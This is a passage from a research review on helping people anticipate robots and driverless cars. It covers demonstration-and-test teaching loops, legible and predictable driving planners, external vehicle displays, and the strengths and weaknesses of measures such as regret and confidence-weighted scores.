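| Both | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Average regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations only (p = 0.027). Adding only tests and feedback to the demonstrations produced about three-quarters of that improvement, but regret in that group did not differ significantly from regret in either of the other groups. In the delivery game, the remedial demonstrations and extra tests seem to have added almost nothing.

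Most of the improvement came from the skateboard game, where the difference between the full loop and demonstrations only was significant (p = 0.014). Lee and colleagues suggest that their method helps more in harder domains, and the skateboard game seems to have been harder, since participants rated their understanding of it lower. But the regret figures in the table exaggerate the difference between the games. The researchers scaled each game's weights to length 1, so wasting one ordinary step adds about 0.72 to regret in the skateboard game and only 0.21 in the delivery game. Measured in steps, the full loop still helped more in the skateboard game, saving people about 0.4 of a step per prediction compared with 0.24 in the delivery game.

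Lee, Simmons and Admoni say in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)* that, as well as measuring regret, they considered scoring each route as right or wrong, which gave no significant results. People who had the full loop therefore made less serious mistakes, but not clearly fewer. Regret is a sensible measure, because a route that is one step too long shows more understanding than one that goes the wrong way. But the researchers settled on it after the simpler score gave no significant results, so the p-value of 0.027 is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

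Participants in the full loop had practised drawing routes, which the final test required, while those who saw only demonstrations had not. Some of the benefit may come from this practice rather than from the robot's choice of remedial material. A stricter comparison would give some people the remedial demonstrations and tests that the robot had chosen for someone else. The groups also took part at different times, because the researchers ran the full loop first to decide how many demonstrations and tests to give the others.

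The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, how much each demonstration or test had helped, and how engaged they had been. In the skateboard game, people who got tests and feedback without remedial teaching found the lessons more frustrating and confusing than people who saw only demonstrations. Several of them asked for more demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues suspect that people get annoyed when they learn they are wrong and get no further help. The full loop could also be discouraging, as one participant wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

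### Whether to tell people the weights

In his thesis, Lee also reports asking participants to guess the weights. He checked only the signs, meaning whether people knew which features gained points and which lost them. Just over half of the answers were right, with little difference between the groups. This surprised him, and he thinks it suggests that people don't infer objectives the way his algorithms assume. But the question may have underestimated what some participants knew, because a person can have a feel for a robot's trade-offs without being able to put numbers on them.

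If people find the weights so hard to infer, the robot could simply state them. Sanneman and Shah had found that this worked better than showing highlights of the robot's behaviour. Lee compared three groups of 68 people: one saw the weights as numbers and a bar chart, one had the full loop, and one had both. The numbers stayed on the screen during the test, so nobody had to remember them. (The results for the full loop match those of the earlier study, so he probably reused that group.)

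| Game | Weights only | Full loop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

People who saw only the weights had by far the highest regret, although they rated their understanding higher than people who had the full loop did. They had enough information to work out the robot's best route, but doing so would have meant comparing many possible routes by arithmetic. Models of the learner usually assume that a learner who knows the robot's objective can work out its behaviour. These results suggest that people need to be taught how to do this too.

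The comparison was somewhat unfair because people who saw only the weights had never watched the robot move or drawn a route before the test. A few worked examples, without adaptive teaching, might have closed much of the gap. Adding the weights to the full loop did not significantly change regret, but people found the combined lessons more engaging and thought they learned more from them.

### Correcting a wrong route

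All of these demonstrations showed the robot behaving correctly. Robohub's *How to help humans understand robots* reports that Booth and colleagues recommended showing people negative examples as well. Mathematics teachers do something similar when they put a wrong solution on the board and ask the class to find the error. In some classroom studies, students who had corrected mistakes remembered more, but this benefit appeared only on a later test.

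Narayan tried this with robots in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026. She used the same two games and a fixed sequence of demonstrations and tests from Lee and colleagues' work, with feedback on wrong answers but no remedial teaching. The three groups differed only in their task in the tests during the lesson. Fourteen people drew the robot's route as usual, 13 drew the route and explained their reasoning in writing, and 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the correct one.

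Narayan took the wrong route for each test from the answers of Lee and colleagues' participants, choosing the one they had drawn most often. If no single route stood out, she looked for several that could have come from the same mistaken belief, such as mud carrying a smaller penalty than two steps, and used the most common of those.

All 39 people took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan had expected that correcting wrong routes would lead to the best predictions, the best retention, the highest ratings of improved understanding and the most effort. The results supported none of these hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in either test, in how much their scores changed between the two, or in their ratings.

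The results leaned in the direction Narayan expected, but differences this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the change in correct routes and 0.23 for the change in regret). From the first test to the second, both groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right, while the group that only drew routes got slightly fewer. Regret fell most among the people who explained their own answers and rose among those who only drew routes. Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, and five of the 13 who had explained their own answers did not return. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

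### What people wrote about their reasoning

Earlier studies had mostly relied on optional comments to find out how people reason about a robot, but 25 of Narayan's participants had to explain their reasoning throughout the lessons. Two people sorted the resulting 363 explanations into five types. Some referred to features and their costs, such as a remark that fetching the green shape would make the route too long to be worth it. Others referred to earlier demonstrations ("I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously"), restated the task, or said how confident or confused the participant was. The fifth type covered everything else.

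Reasoning about costs and trade-offs was the most common type, and the main one for 15 of the 25 people. Only two mainly described copying. The 15 generally predicted the robot better than the others, both immediately and a day later. Narayan concludes that this supports modelling people as inverse reinforcement learners.

This evidence is weak, though. In these studies, the researchers had told people which features affected the score, so people would naturally write about those features however they had chosen their route. Asking for a reason may also have made people think about what affected the score when they would otherwise have copied the demonstrations. The two people who sorted the explanations agreed on 78% of those they both read, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa 0.63).

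The comparison of scores is even weaker because the other groups had between one and four people each. Attentive participants may also have been better at predicting and more likely to write about trade-offs. The same doubt applied to the coloured grid in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*.

### Teaching several people at once

Testing each learner becomes more complicated when a robot has to teach a group. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency team building shelters after an earthquake. The team is given a robot that fetches supplies but has trouble crossing rubble and sometimes prefers to recharge. Everyone needs to learn how the robot behaves quickly and from the same demonstrations, but some will learn faster than others.

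Jayaraman and colleagues gave each team member a particle filter and added filters for the whole team. One represents the team's common belief, which is what fits every member's answers, and another represents the joint belief, which covers what at least one member believes. Suppose one person's answers suggest that crossing rubble counts as two to four steps, another's two to six, and a third's three to eight. The common belief is then three to four steps, and the joint belief is two to eight. If nothing fits everyone's answers, the robot leaves out whoever conflicts with the majority.

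The robot can choose demonstrations to suit either of these beliefs, or the beliefs of the member who currently knows the least or the most. In each case, it moves on only when every member has learned the current limit.

The researchers simulated 300 teams of three, with different mixes of novices and proficient learners. The learners differed in how much they learned from a demonstration, based on estimates from people in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. They learned more after feedback, especially if they had just made a mistake.

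Teaching the whole team together took an average of 7.67 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.13 when the robot taught the members one after another. The members ended up knowing about as much either way. Group teaching saves the robot's time but not necessarily the learners', because each of the three members needed fewer than six rounds on average when taught separately. A team whose members have other work to do while they wait might therefore prefer separate lessons.

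None of the four ways of choosing group demonstrations was best overall. Teams of proficient learners learned more when the robot used the team's common or joint belief, and teams of novices learned more when it focused on an individual. A robot would therefore need to find out how quickly its learners learn before choosing an approach. Jayaraman and colleagues tested only simulated learners, who could not talk to each other. In a real team, someone who understood why the robot avoided the rubble might tell the others.

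These learners also shared the same idea of how the world works. When learners' ideas differ, one lesson may not be enough for all of them, as Lopes and Melo (2019) showed mathematically in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*. Their learners have to carry out a task themselves and differ in ability. For example, they might choose between a small reward that is easy to reach and one twice as large that takes a difficult manoeuvre. A learner who always succeeds at the manoeuvre should go for the larger reward, and one who hardly ever does should take the smaller. If the teacher demonstrates the manoeuvre, the second learner will wrongly infer that the larger reward is valuable enough to justify very poor odds.

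Lopes and Melo proved that for any demonstration that leaves out at least one state, there are two possible learners who would infer different policies from it. They constructed the pair for the proof, so the result doesn't show how often the problem would arise among real people. But something similar could happen to people trying to predict a robot. Suppose they watch it go around some mud. Someone who thinks it might get stuck could attribute the detour to that risk, while someone who thinks it can cross safely would infer a penalty for mud. They would then disagree about what it will do when the mud is shallow.

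### From screens to physical robots

The lessons in these studies took place on small grids, where a program can list every environment the robot might show. Lee and colleagues say their method would first have to divide a continuous world into a finite set of situations. A physical robot also can't rearrange a building site to create the ideal remedial demonstration, so it would probably have to use a simulation or wait for a suitable situation.

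In *AToM* (2025), ten people each walked through a doorway 20 times while a wheeled robot tried to use it too. The robot kept updating its model of each person as that person adapted to it. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but decided to give way after round 15. The robot moved more efficiently when people behaved consistently, and there were no collisions. The experiment studied the robot's predictions of people rather than their predictions of the robot, but it shows that a person's way of dealing with a robot can still be changing after a dozen encounters. A robot that tested its learner only once could soon have an outdated model of what she expects.

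*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a study in which a robot arm in a university lobby repeatedly tried to place soup cans on a shelf. Passers-by watched, then rated how useful different kinds of information would be for deciding whether to use such a robot. The ratings can help designers decide what to tell people, but they don't measure whether watching the arm helped anyone predict its next attempt.

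Formal tests may also be impractical for people who are busy working with a robot. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot learn what people expect from their corrections while it is acting, since full demonstrations can be expensive or physically impractical. For instance, if someone pushes a robot's arm off its path, the push shows where the motion departed from what she wanted or expected. The robot could treat the push much as Lee and colleagues' robot treats a wrong answer, but it would first have to work out whether she had misunderstood its objective or disagreed with it.

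## Readable and unsurprising driving on public roads (2018–2026)

A rider who takes the same driverless car to work every morning has time to get used to how it drives, and could sit through a lesson of demonstrations and tests. A cyclist who meets the car at a junction has a few seconds, and may never see it again. The rider knows where the car is going and wants to know how it will get there, for instance whether it will squeeze into a tight gap or brake and wait, while the cyclist wants to know whether it is about to turn across her path.

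The rider therefore mainly needs predictable driving, and the cyclist needs legible driving. Figalova, He and colleagues argue in *Perceived Safety and Predictability of Human/AV Interactions* (2023) that people inside an automated car must be able to understand and predict it, because unexpected behaviour lowers their trust and willingness to use it. Predictability seems to matter to other drivers too. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig used inverse reinforcement learning to model how people change lanes on a highway, and their model fitted human driving better when it included how unpredictable the surrounding cars were.

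Often a car can be both readable and unsurprising, as when it indicates, waits for a gap and moves over at an ordinary pace. The two goals conflict when ordinary driving leaves the car's plan unclear. In dense traffic, a car that stays in the middle of its lane until a gap opens looks just like one that doesn't intend to change lanes. It can show its plan by edging over early, but other drivers may find that pushy or speed up to close the gap.

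### Adding legibility to a planner

Brüdigam, Ahmic and colleagues (2018), in *Legible Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving on Highways*, wrote this choice into a car's planning software. Their planner repeatedly works out the next four seconds of driving by minimising

J = J_gen + w_leg · J_leg

The first term, J_gen, is the cost of ordinary driving. It grows with hard acceleration, quick steering changes, pointing away from the direction of the road, and straying from a preferred gap of 45 metres to the vehicle ahead. The second is the cost of being hard to read,

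J_leg = Σⱼ 1 / (c + P(M | sⱼ))

where P(M | sⱼ) is the probability that another driver, seeing the car's state at step j, gives to the manoeuvre M that the car is really planning. The small constant c prevents division by zero.

In their simulated example, the automated car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane highway, behind a slower vehicle, and a faster car is coming up in the left lane. The automated car plans to let the faster car past before overtaking, but the other driver can't tell whether it will pull out in front of her. The simulation assumes that she judges the probability of its pulling out first as

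P(overtake) = 0.2 · exp(y − y_left) + 0.8 · exp(0.2 · (40 − gap))

Here y is the automated car's sideways position in metres, y_left is the furthest left it can go within its lane, and the gap to the vehicle ahead is at least 40 metres. She goes past only when she is more than 85% sure that the car will stay in its lane. The formula gives these values:

| Position in the lane | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Probability that the car will stay in its lane |
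|---|---|---|
| Centre | 45 m | 0.67 |
| Right edge | 45 m | 0.70 |
| Centre | 50 m | 0.86 |
| Right edge | 50 m | 0.89 |

She therefore learns much more from the car dropping back than from it moving to the right. To signal the opposite plan, the car would have to keep to the left edge of its lane and reduce its following distance to within about a metre of the minimum gap. At its starting speed of 29 metres per second, it would then be about 1.4 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, which many people would consider aggressive.

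The weight w_leg determines how much ordinary driving quality the car gives up to be understood by people outside it. Holding a gap of 50 metres instead of 45 adds 2.5 to J_gen at every time step and lowers J_leg by about 0.32, which isn't worthwhile with a weight of 1. With the weight of 100 that Brüdigam and colleagues used, the weighted reduction is about 32. Braking at 3 metres per second squared adds only 9, so the reduction also justifies some braking firm enough for the riders to feel.

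With a weight of 0, the simulated driver behind was unsure what the automated car would do and slowed down, so neither car overtook. With a weight of 100, the automated car dropped back and moved right, and the other car accelerated past. The test involved no people, and its result is weak evidence that the method would work on a road, because the simulated driver formed her beliefs with the same formula the planner used to influence them.

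Brüdigam and colleagues argue that safety doesn't suffer, because the limits on gap, lane position and acceleration apply whatever the weight, and the car can abandon its manoeuvre if another driver responds aggressively. But a real driver might misread the signal. A car that slows down and drifts to the right could be letting someone past, or it could be about to leave the highway or break down. The formula leaves out these other explanations, as do the models of people watching a robot arm.

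### Penalising surprise

A planner can instead try to do what others already expect. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, minimise

J = Σₖ [ Jₖ + γᵏ λ KL(qₖ ‖ pₖ) ]

where Jₖ is the ordinary driving cost at step k, qₖ describes where the car plans to be, and pₖ describes where others expect it to be. The KL divergence measures how far the plan departs from the expectation. If both are bell curves of the same width σ with centres a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²), so straying twice as far from what people expect costs four times as much. The discount γ makes later steps count for less, since expectations about them will change anyway. To estimate what others expect, the car applies its traffic-prediction software to itself.

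Too large a weight λ can keep the car from reaching its destination. In one simulation, a robot had two possible goals, and an observer gave a probability of 0.7 to the wrong one. When λ was 20 or 40, the robot strengthened her mistaken belief by trying to match her expectation. The penalty for turning towards the real goal then grew at every step, and the robot failed to reach it. A legible planner would have moved clearly away from the wrong goal at the start. With smaller weights, the robot corrected the observer's belief more gradually.

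Doing the expected thing works well when the problem is deciding who goes first. Without the penalty, simulated cars got stuck waiting for each other in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs at a lane merge, but they never got stuck with it. However, each car could estimate fairly well what the others expected of it because they all used the same prediction software, which people don't share. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt one prediction model as an industry standard, which might also give other road users a single driving style to learn instead of one for each company.

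The researchers also put a simulated car into four recorded scenes of real traffic. Without the penalty, it collided in 27% to 87% of runs, depending on the scene. With λ = 75 it never collided, but with λ = 120 it collided in 23% of runs in one scene. The researchers attribute the collisions without the penalty to the prediction software, which was trained on human driving and made poor forecasts when the simulated car drove differently from a human. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react, so these percentages don't measure how often such a car would crash in real traffic.

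### Edging into the next lane

In *Coming In!*, Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond when a car tries to merge in front of them. Fourteen licensed drivers sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a busy two-lane street, 20 metres behind the car in front. A car in the next lane then tried to move into the gap. Participants pressed a button if they noticed a request to merge and were willing to grant it; they didn't have to drive.

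| Signal | What the other car did | Share who let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | Moved 0.75 metres towards the participant's lane | 100% |
| Turn signal | Indicated without moving over | 54% |
| Body roll | Tilted 2.5 degrees to the left | 46% |
| Gap matching | Drove up to the car in front of the participant, then slowed to stay beside the gap | 46% |
| None | Drove alongside | 0% |

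Sideways movement got the highest ratings for clarity and for willingness to let the car in, but people also found it the most aggressive. One participant was angry that the car tried to get in where there wasn't enough room, and others felt unsafe. It is hard to tell whether people let the car in because they understood its request or because they feared a collision, since pressing the button makes sense either way.

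With so few people, the success rates are only rough, and the figures of 46% and 54% fit 13 answers rather than 14. A turn signal came on after the sideways movement, the body roll and the gap matching, so nobody judged any of them entirely by itself. Because the signal followed all three, it cannot explain why sideways movement did best.

The size of the movement may explain some of the aggressiveness. Earlier research compared shifts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 metres and found that drivers considered 0.5 metres significantly more cooperative. This study used 0.75 metres because it was easier to see in the virtual scene. A smaller or slower shift might be nearly as clear and less unpleasant, but the study tested only one shift.

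Sideways position mattered less to people's predictions in a study of a different manoeuvre. In *Human predictions of another vehicle at an intersection*, Sluimer (2025) showed 30 people 168 traffic scenes for five seconds each and asked which way the other vehicle would go. The vehicle's heading and its position relative to the viewer most influenced both their predictions and their confidence. Turn signals and braking had less effect on the predicted direction but significantly affected confidence. The vehicle's sideways offset had no significant effect.

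The two results are compatible. A car that edges towards the next lane is probably changing lanes, whereas a car slightly to one side at a junction could be preparing to turn that way, swinging wide to turn the other way, or driving carelessly. A legible turn may therefore depend more on pointing the car in the new direction early. Some people would probably still misread the turn, because Sluimer found that predictions were inconsistent even though participants had nothing else to attend to.

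### Who goes first at a narrow passage

When two cars approach a gap that only one can pass through, and neither has priority, each driver has to work out whether the other will yield. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023), in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, set up this situation on a test track, with 24 people driving their own cars. The oncoming car had stickers and a fake sensor that made it look automated. A person hidden in a car-seat costume was driving it, and none of the participants suspected this.

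The hidden driver approached assertively at a constant speed, defensively as if to yield, or neutrally. A display on the front of the car matched the first two styles. A white bar spread outwards to show that the car would go first, and two bars closed towards the centre to show that it would yield. The display was off in the neutral condition. Each participant encountered each version three times.

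| Oncoming car | Participant went first | Participant waited |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive, display on | 19 | 53 |
| Defensive, display on | 64 | 8 |
| Neutral, display off | 32 | 40 |

The paper's text reverses passing and waiting in places, but its odds ratios agree with these counts. The signals clearly affected what people did, especially when the car was yielding. With the neutral car, people relied on its speed, distance from the gap and position on the road. They expected a car in the middle of the road to drive through and one further to the right to wait.

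The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the car's movement, because the display and the driving style always changed together. When participants explained why they yielded to the assertive car or went ahead of the defensive one, about half of their reasons mentioned the display. But the researchers had explained the display beforehand and told them nothing about the driving styles. The cars also approached at only about 10 to 12 kilometres per hour, so people had much more time to decide than they would at normal speeds.

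Understanding the car didn't always lead people to cooperate with it. Participants gave 23 reasons for going first against the assertive car, and in eight of these they said they wanted to see what it would do. Twice, a participant insisted on going first when the car was already in the narrow passage, and the hidden driver had to reverse out. People might do this more often if a car makes it obvious that it will yield, and one participant argued that automated cars should insist on their right of way so that people don't take advantage of them. Eleven of the 24 participants thought the car should always yield in unclear situations, and the other 13 wanted it to adapt to what the human driver was doing.

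### Lights and screens on the outside

A display can show a car's plan without changing its path, so in principle it could make the car legible without making its movements surprising. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) saw value in both visual and movement signals.

But people have to learn what a new signal means. Eleven of the participants at the narrow passage wanted colours on the display, particularly red and green, but they didn't agree on what the colours should mean. A green light could mean that the car is about to go or that the other driver should go.

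A display can also persuade people to ignore what the car is doing. In five of the trials in which the display showed that the car would yield, participants felt unsure because the car seemed to be coming too fast, but they trusted the display and went anyway. The display was right in these trials. If it had been faulty, the car's speed would have been better evidence.

### People who meet the cars every day

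Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025), in *It's just another car driving*, interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars on US streets. They counted how many people brought up each theme:

| Theme | Number of people |
|---|---|
| The cars drive cautiously or hesitantly | 32 |
| The cars stop or get stuck and block traffic | 27 |
| The interviewee has become familiar with the cars | 24 |
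| The cars drive much as people do | 23 |
| The interviewee is more careful around them | 19 |
| It is unclear what the cars will do next | 18 |
| The interviewee lets them go first | 17 |
| The cars behave accurately and as expected | 10 |
| Road users take advantage of the cars | 10 |

These numbers reflect only what interviewees mentioned, so someone who didn't call the cars predictable may still have thought they were. The same person could also describe a car as predictable in one situation and baffling in another. Some interviewees also talked about Teslas with a driver at the wheel, so not every remark concerns driverless cars.

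Cautious driving can be hard to predict. A car that brakes whenever it is uncertain may stop where no human driver would, and the people behind it don't know why it stopped or for how long. Seventeen interviewees described more frustration or anger in situations like this.

Many people responded by staying out of the way. One said of meeting such a car on foot, "I probably won't cross in front of it." Twenty people were unsure whether the cars had detected them. A planner that communicates only its own next move would not resolve this doubt, because a pedestrian who sees a car slow down may still wonder whether it is slowing for her or for the junction behind her.

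The interviewees liked the idea of external signals. Thirty-seven supported screens with symbols or text, and 32 wanted to know what the car was going to do. But 16 thought the messages unnecessary because the cars already drove so carefully, and eight saw them as a temporary way to build trust. In the earlier experiments that Nordhoff and colleagues review, external displays led pedestrians to cross sooner in some cases and made no difference in others.

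The interviews also show that people outside the car can learn its style over time. Someone who passes the same fleet every day may have seen more of its driving than an occasional rider has. They still have only seconds to judge each encounter, but they already have expectations of how the car will behave. Ten people described cutting the cars off, slowing them down or stepping out in front of them, which shows how much someone might come to rely on such expectations.

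### What riders see on a screen

Riders have time to look at explanations as well as the road. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (*Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, 2025) showed 50 people online videos of city drives, one every morning and one every evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs that the car had supposedly detected. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software expected them to cross. The researchers deliberately left in the software's occasional mistakes so that people would see its limits.

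People's ratings of the car improved over the three days. On scales from 1 to 5, average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 and predictability from 3.83 to 4.05. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.94 to 1.60. The displays may not have caused any of these increases, because there was no comparison group that went without them. Everyone saw the same videos in the same order, so later drives may have been easier to watch, or people may have relaxed after several journeys without an accident.

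These displays gave riders only indirect help in anticipating the car. A rider who sees that a pedestrian is about to cross can guess that the car will brake, but the screen doesn't show how early or how hard. Participants' answers to a separate question about whether it was clear what the car would do next did not change significantly overall from day to day (p = 0.19). Participants asked for a display of the car's intended path.

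The link between the display and the driving was also artificial. The researchers ran their software on recorded videos, so its mistakes did not affect what the car did. In a real car, failing to detect a pedestrian could lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, and riders who saw one might not become more trusting.

Information about the manoeuvre itself may be more useful. In a driving-simulator experiment that Figalova and colleagues describe, spoken information about manoeuvres helped people understand the automation. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Omeiza and colleagues in which explanations of why a car acted improved people's ability to predict it without directly increasing their trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed the benefit.

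### When an update changes the driving

A company can change how its whole fleet drives without changing anything people can see. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its driverless taxis because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company is making the repair through a software update, so the taxis can stay in service. More changes are likely as the fleet expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August, and that they kept meeting situations they had no script for.

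That recall concerned specific faults rather than how assertively the cars drive, but an update could also make a fleet more assertive. The people Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed described cars from April 2024 or earlier. Anyone who learned then that the cars would always give way, and still steps in front of them or cuts them off, would be in danger if newer software braked later or took more gaps in traffic. A newcomer to the city might be safer, because she would have no reason to expect the cars to yield.

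Riders would face a milder version of the problem. In the merging example, suppose an update lowers the car's weight on closeness, *a*, from 1.1 to 0.9. The car still merges ahead when the gap is roomy and drops behind when it is tight, but with the gap in between, it now merges ahead instead of dropping behind. A rider could therefore take many trips after the update without seeing anything new, then be startled the first time the car merges into a gap it used to leave.

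A taxi company could prepare its riders by showing them a situation where the old and new software differ most, as Solomon and colleagues did in their policy-update experiment. Its app could show a short clip of the old and new merges side by side. Pedestrians and other drivers don't use the app while on the road, so for them the company might have to introduce a more assertive style gradually, or make the cars signal more clearly for a while after the change.

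## How studies measure anticipation (2014–2026)

To test whether demonstrations help people anticipate a robot, researchers have asked participants to pick its next action from several videos, draw the path they expect, say when they would take over, or state which features count most in its decisions. They have also asked participants how well they think they understand the robot. The choice of measure can change the result. In one of Lee's experiments, people who saw only the robot's weights thought they understood it better than people who had the full loop of demonstrations and tests, but they predicted its behavior much worse.

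### Picking the robot's trajectory

A person who picks the robot's trajectory from several options only has to recognise it. This format suits arms and cars, whose motion most people could not draw or reproduce at the controls. With three options, guessing gives 33%, but people who have never seen the robot may already score much higher. Before any training, people scored 62% on HERB's natural motion but only 34% on its less natural motion. To measure how much a lesson taught, researchers therefore need an untrained group or a test beforehand.

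The score also depends on how researchers choose the wrong options. Dragan and Srinivasa required them to look different from the right one, while Huang and colleagues required them to earn less reward. An option can meet one rule but not the other, since a path 20 centimetres away can earn almost the same reward, and a path that looks nearly identical can earn much less.

In Huang and colleagues' six-question test, someone who could predict the car's manoeuvre but had to guess between its two versions would have a 34% chance of getting at least four answers right. Someone guessing among all four options would have a 4% chance. A score of four is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the car's finer trade-offs. Researchers could learn more from the same answers by scoring the manoeuvre and the version separately.

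### Adding confidence to the score

Huang and colleagues used a signed confidence score, which adds a person's confidence, from 1 to 7, for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Suppose Ann and Ben each get four of six answers right. Ann's confidence is 6 when she is right and 7 when she is wrong, so she averages (4 × 6 − 2 × 7)/6 = 1.67. Ben's is 4 when he is right and 1 when he is wrong, so he averages (4 × 4 − 2 × 1)/6 = 2.33. Ben deserves the higher score because he can tell which of his predictions are doubtful and would probably be careful when relying on them.

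Three more invented people show where the score goes wrong.

| Person | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 of 6 | 6 | 7 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 4 of 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Carla | 4 of 6 | 7 | 7 | 2.33 |
| Dev | 3 of 6 | 7 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Eve | 6 of 6 | 2 | – | 2.00 |

Carla is certain of every answer and ties with Ben. Eve makes no mistakes but scores less than either of them because she reports lower confidence. Someone with a probability *p* of being right who reports confidence *c* has an expected score of *c*(2*p* − 1). She scores best by reporting 7 whenever *p* is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so the score doesn't reward people for reporting how sure they really are. The average score for guessing also depends on the confidence reported. With four options, a guesser averages −0.5 if she always reports 1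 and −3.5 if she always reports 7.

Even if Huang and colleagues' participants never thought about the score in this way, it mixes what they know with how readily they give a confidence rating of 7, which varies from person to person. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately avoids this problem. Researchers can also ask for a probability for each option and penalise the squared error, since honest probabilities then give the best expected score.

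### Drawing the route

Drawing a route is harder than recognising one, because the person has to plan as the robot would. A random line is almost never right, but someone who always draws the shortest route will be right wherever the robot has no reason to leave it. Researchers can calculate that person's score on any set of tests, and it is a more useful baseline than zero.

Scoring each route as right or wrong hides large differences between mistakes. In this invented scene, the delivery robot loses 1 point per step and 3 for mud, and earns 3.5 for recharging.

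| Route | Steps | Reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's route, around the mud | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Straight through the mud | 6 | −9 | 1 |
| Around the mud and out to a distant charging station | 16 | −12.5 | 4.5 |

Both wrong routes score zero for accuracy, but regret distinguishes them by measuring how much reward each one loses. The person who drew the first route has only slightly misjudged the mud, while the person who drew the second thinks recharging is worth far more than it is.

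The two measures can also rank people in opposite orders. For example, someone who makes the small mistake in four of six tests gets two right and loses an average of 0.67 points per test, while someone who makes the large mistake once gets five right but loses an average of 0.75.

Regret measures how much worse the predicted route is under the robot's objective, which may have little to do with how much the mistake harms the person. The route through the mud scores only one point lower, yet a worker who expects the robot there could be standing on the path it actually takes. If two routes are equally good, predicting either one gives zero regret, although the robot will take only one of them. For people who work near a robot, researchers should also measure how far the predicted path is from the real one.

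Comparing regret across tasks requires a common scale, which is easy to get wrong. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed the score

1 − (R* − R_H) / R*

where R* is the reward of the best route and R_H that of the person's route. This works if rewards are positive. In the example they are all negative, so the robot's own route scores 1, the route through the mud 1.13 and the trip to the charging station 1.56. The worst answer gets the highest score.

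*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) fixes this in a later version of the score, which divides by R* − R⁻ instead, where R⁻ is the reward of the worst possible route. If that reward is −28, the two wrong answers score 0.95 and 0.78. If a tighter time limit raises the worst reward to −18, the same answers score 0.90 and 0.55. Scores from two tasks are therefore comparable only if their worst routes are about equally bad.

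### Deciding when to take over

Researchers can ask people when they would take over from a robot, which tests whether they can turn a prediction into a decision. Simple accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a car would fail in two of nine situations, someone who never takes over is right in seven but misses both failures, while someone who always takes over prevents both failures but is right in only two. Researchers need to report separately how often people take over when the car would fail and when it would not.

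Where a person chooses to stand also depends on a prediction. After training, Dragan and Srinivasa's participants stood about seven inches closer to HERB, but their average rating of how comfortable they would feel working beside it rose only from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7. The rating had little room to rise. A questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour or the danger it created.

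*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a less direct measure, for a robot that has learned its objective imperfectly. The robot first either acts on its current objective or names the feature it is unsure about, then asks the person for demonstrations. The researchers train a new objective on these demonstrations and calculate the true reward of the resulting behaviour. A person who noticed the robot's mistake should give more useful demonstrations, but so should someone who is good at demonstrating. The researchers therefore included a condition in which the robot asked for demonstrations without context.

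### Stating the weights

Asking people about the weights tests their idea of the objective without requiring them to plan. Few people can put numbers on a trade-off, so Sanneman and colleagues ask them to rank the features by importance. They then compare the person's ranking with the true one, pair by pair:

feature ranking = pairs in both rankings / pairs in either ranking

If a person ranks three features and orders two of the three pairs correctly, the score is 2/4, because the person's ranking and the correct one contain four different pairwise orderings in total and share two. Ranking at random gives an average of 0.40 with three features and 0.36 with five, so a score of 0.4 does not show understanding.

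A perfect ranking can still lead to wrong predictions. The delivery robot's weights rank recharging first, mud second and steps third. Someone who thinks recharging is worth 10 steps and crossing mud is as bad as 1.5 steps gets the order right but wrongly expects the robot to cross mud rather than take a two-step detour. Someone else thinks mud is as bad as 3.5 steps and recharging is worth 3. He scores 0.5 because he has mud and recharging in the wrong order, yet he correctly predicts every choice that involves only one patch of mud or only one charging station.

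Ranking also assumes that people know which features matter. Sanneman and Shah proposed testing this by adding irrelevant features to the list. Lee and colleagues told their participants what the features were, so their studies could not show whether people would have noticed the features on their own.

### Rating one's own understanding

Ratings are easy to collect, but they have no right answer, so there is no chance score to compare them with. The midpoint of the scale can't serve as one because it only represents a neutral opinion.

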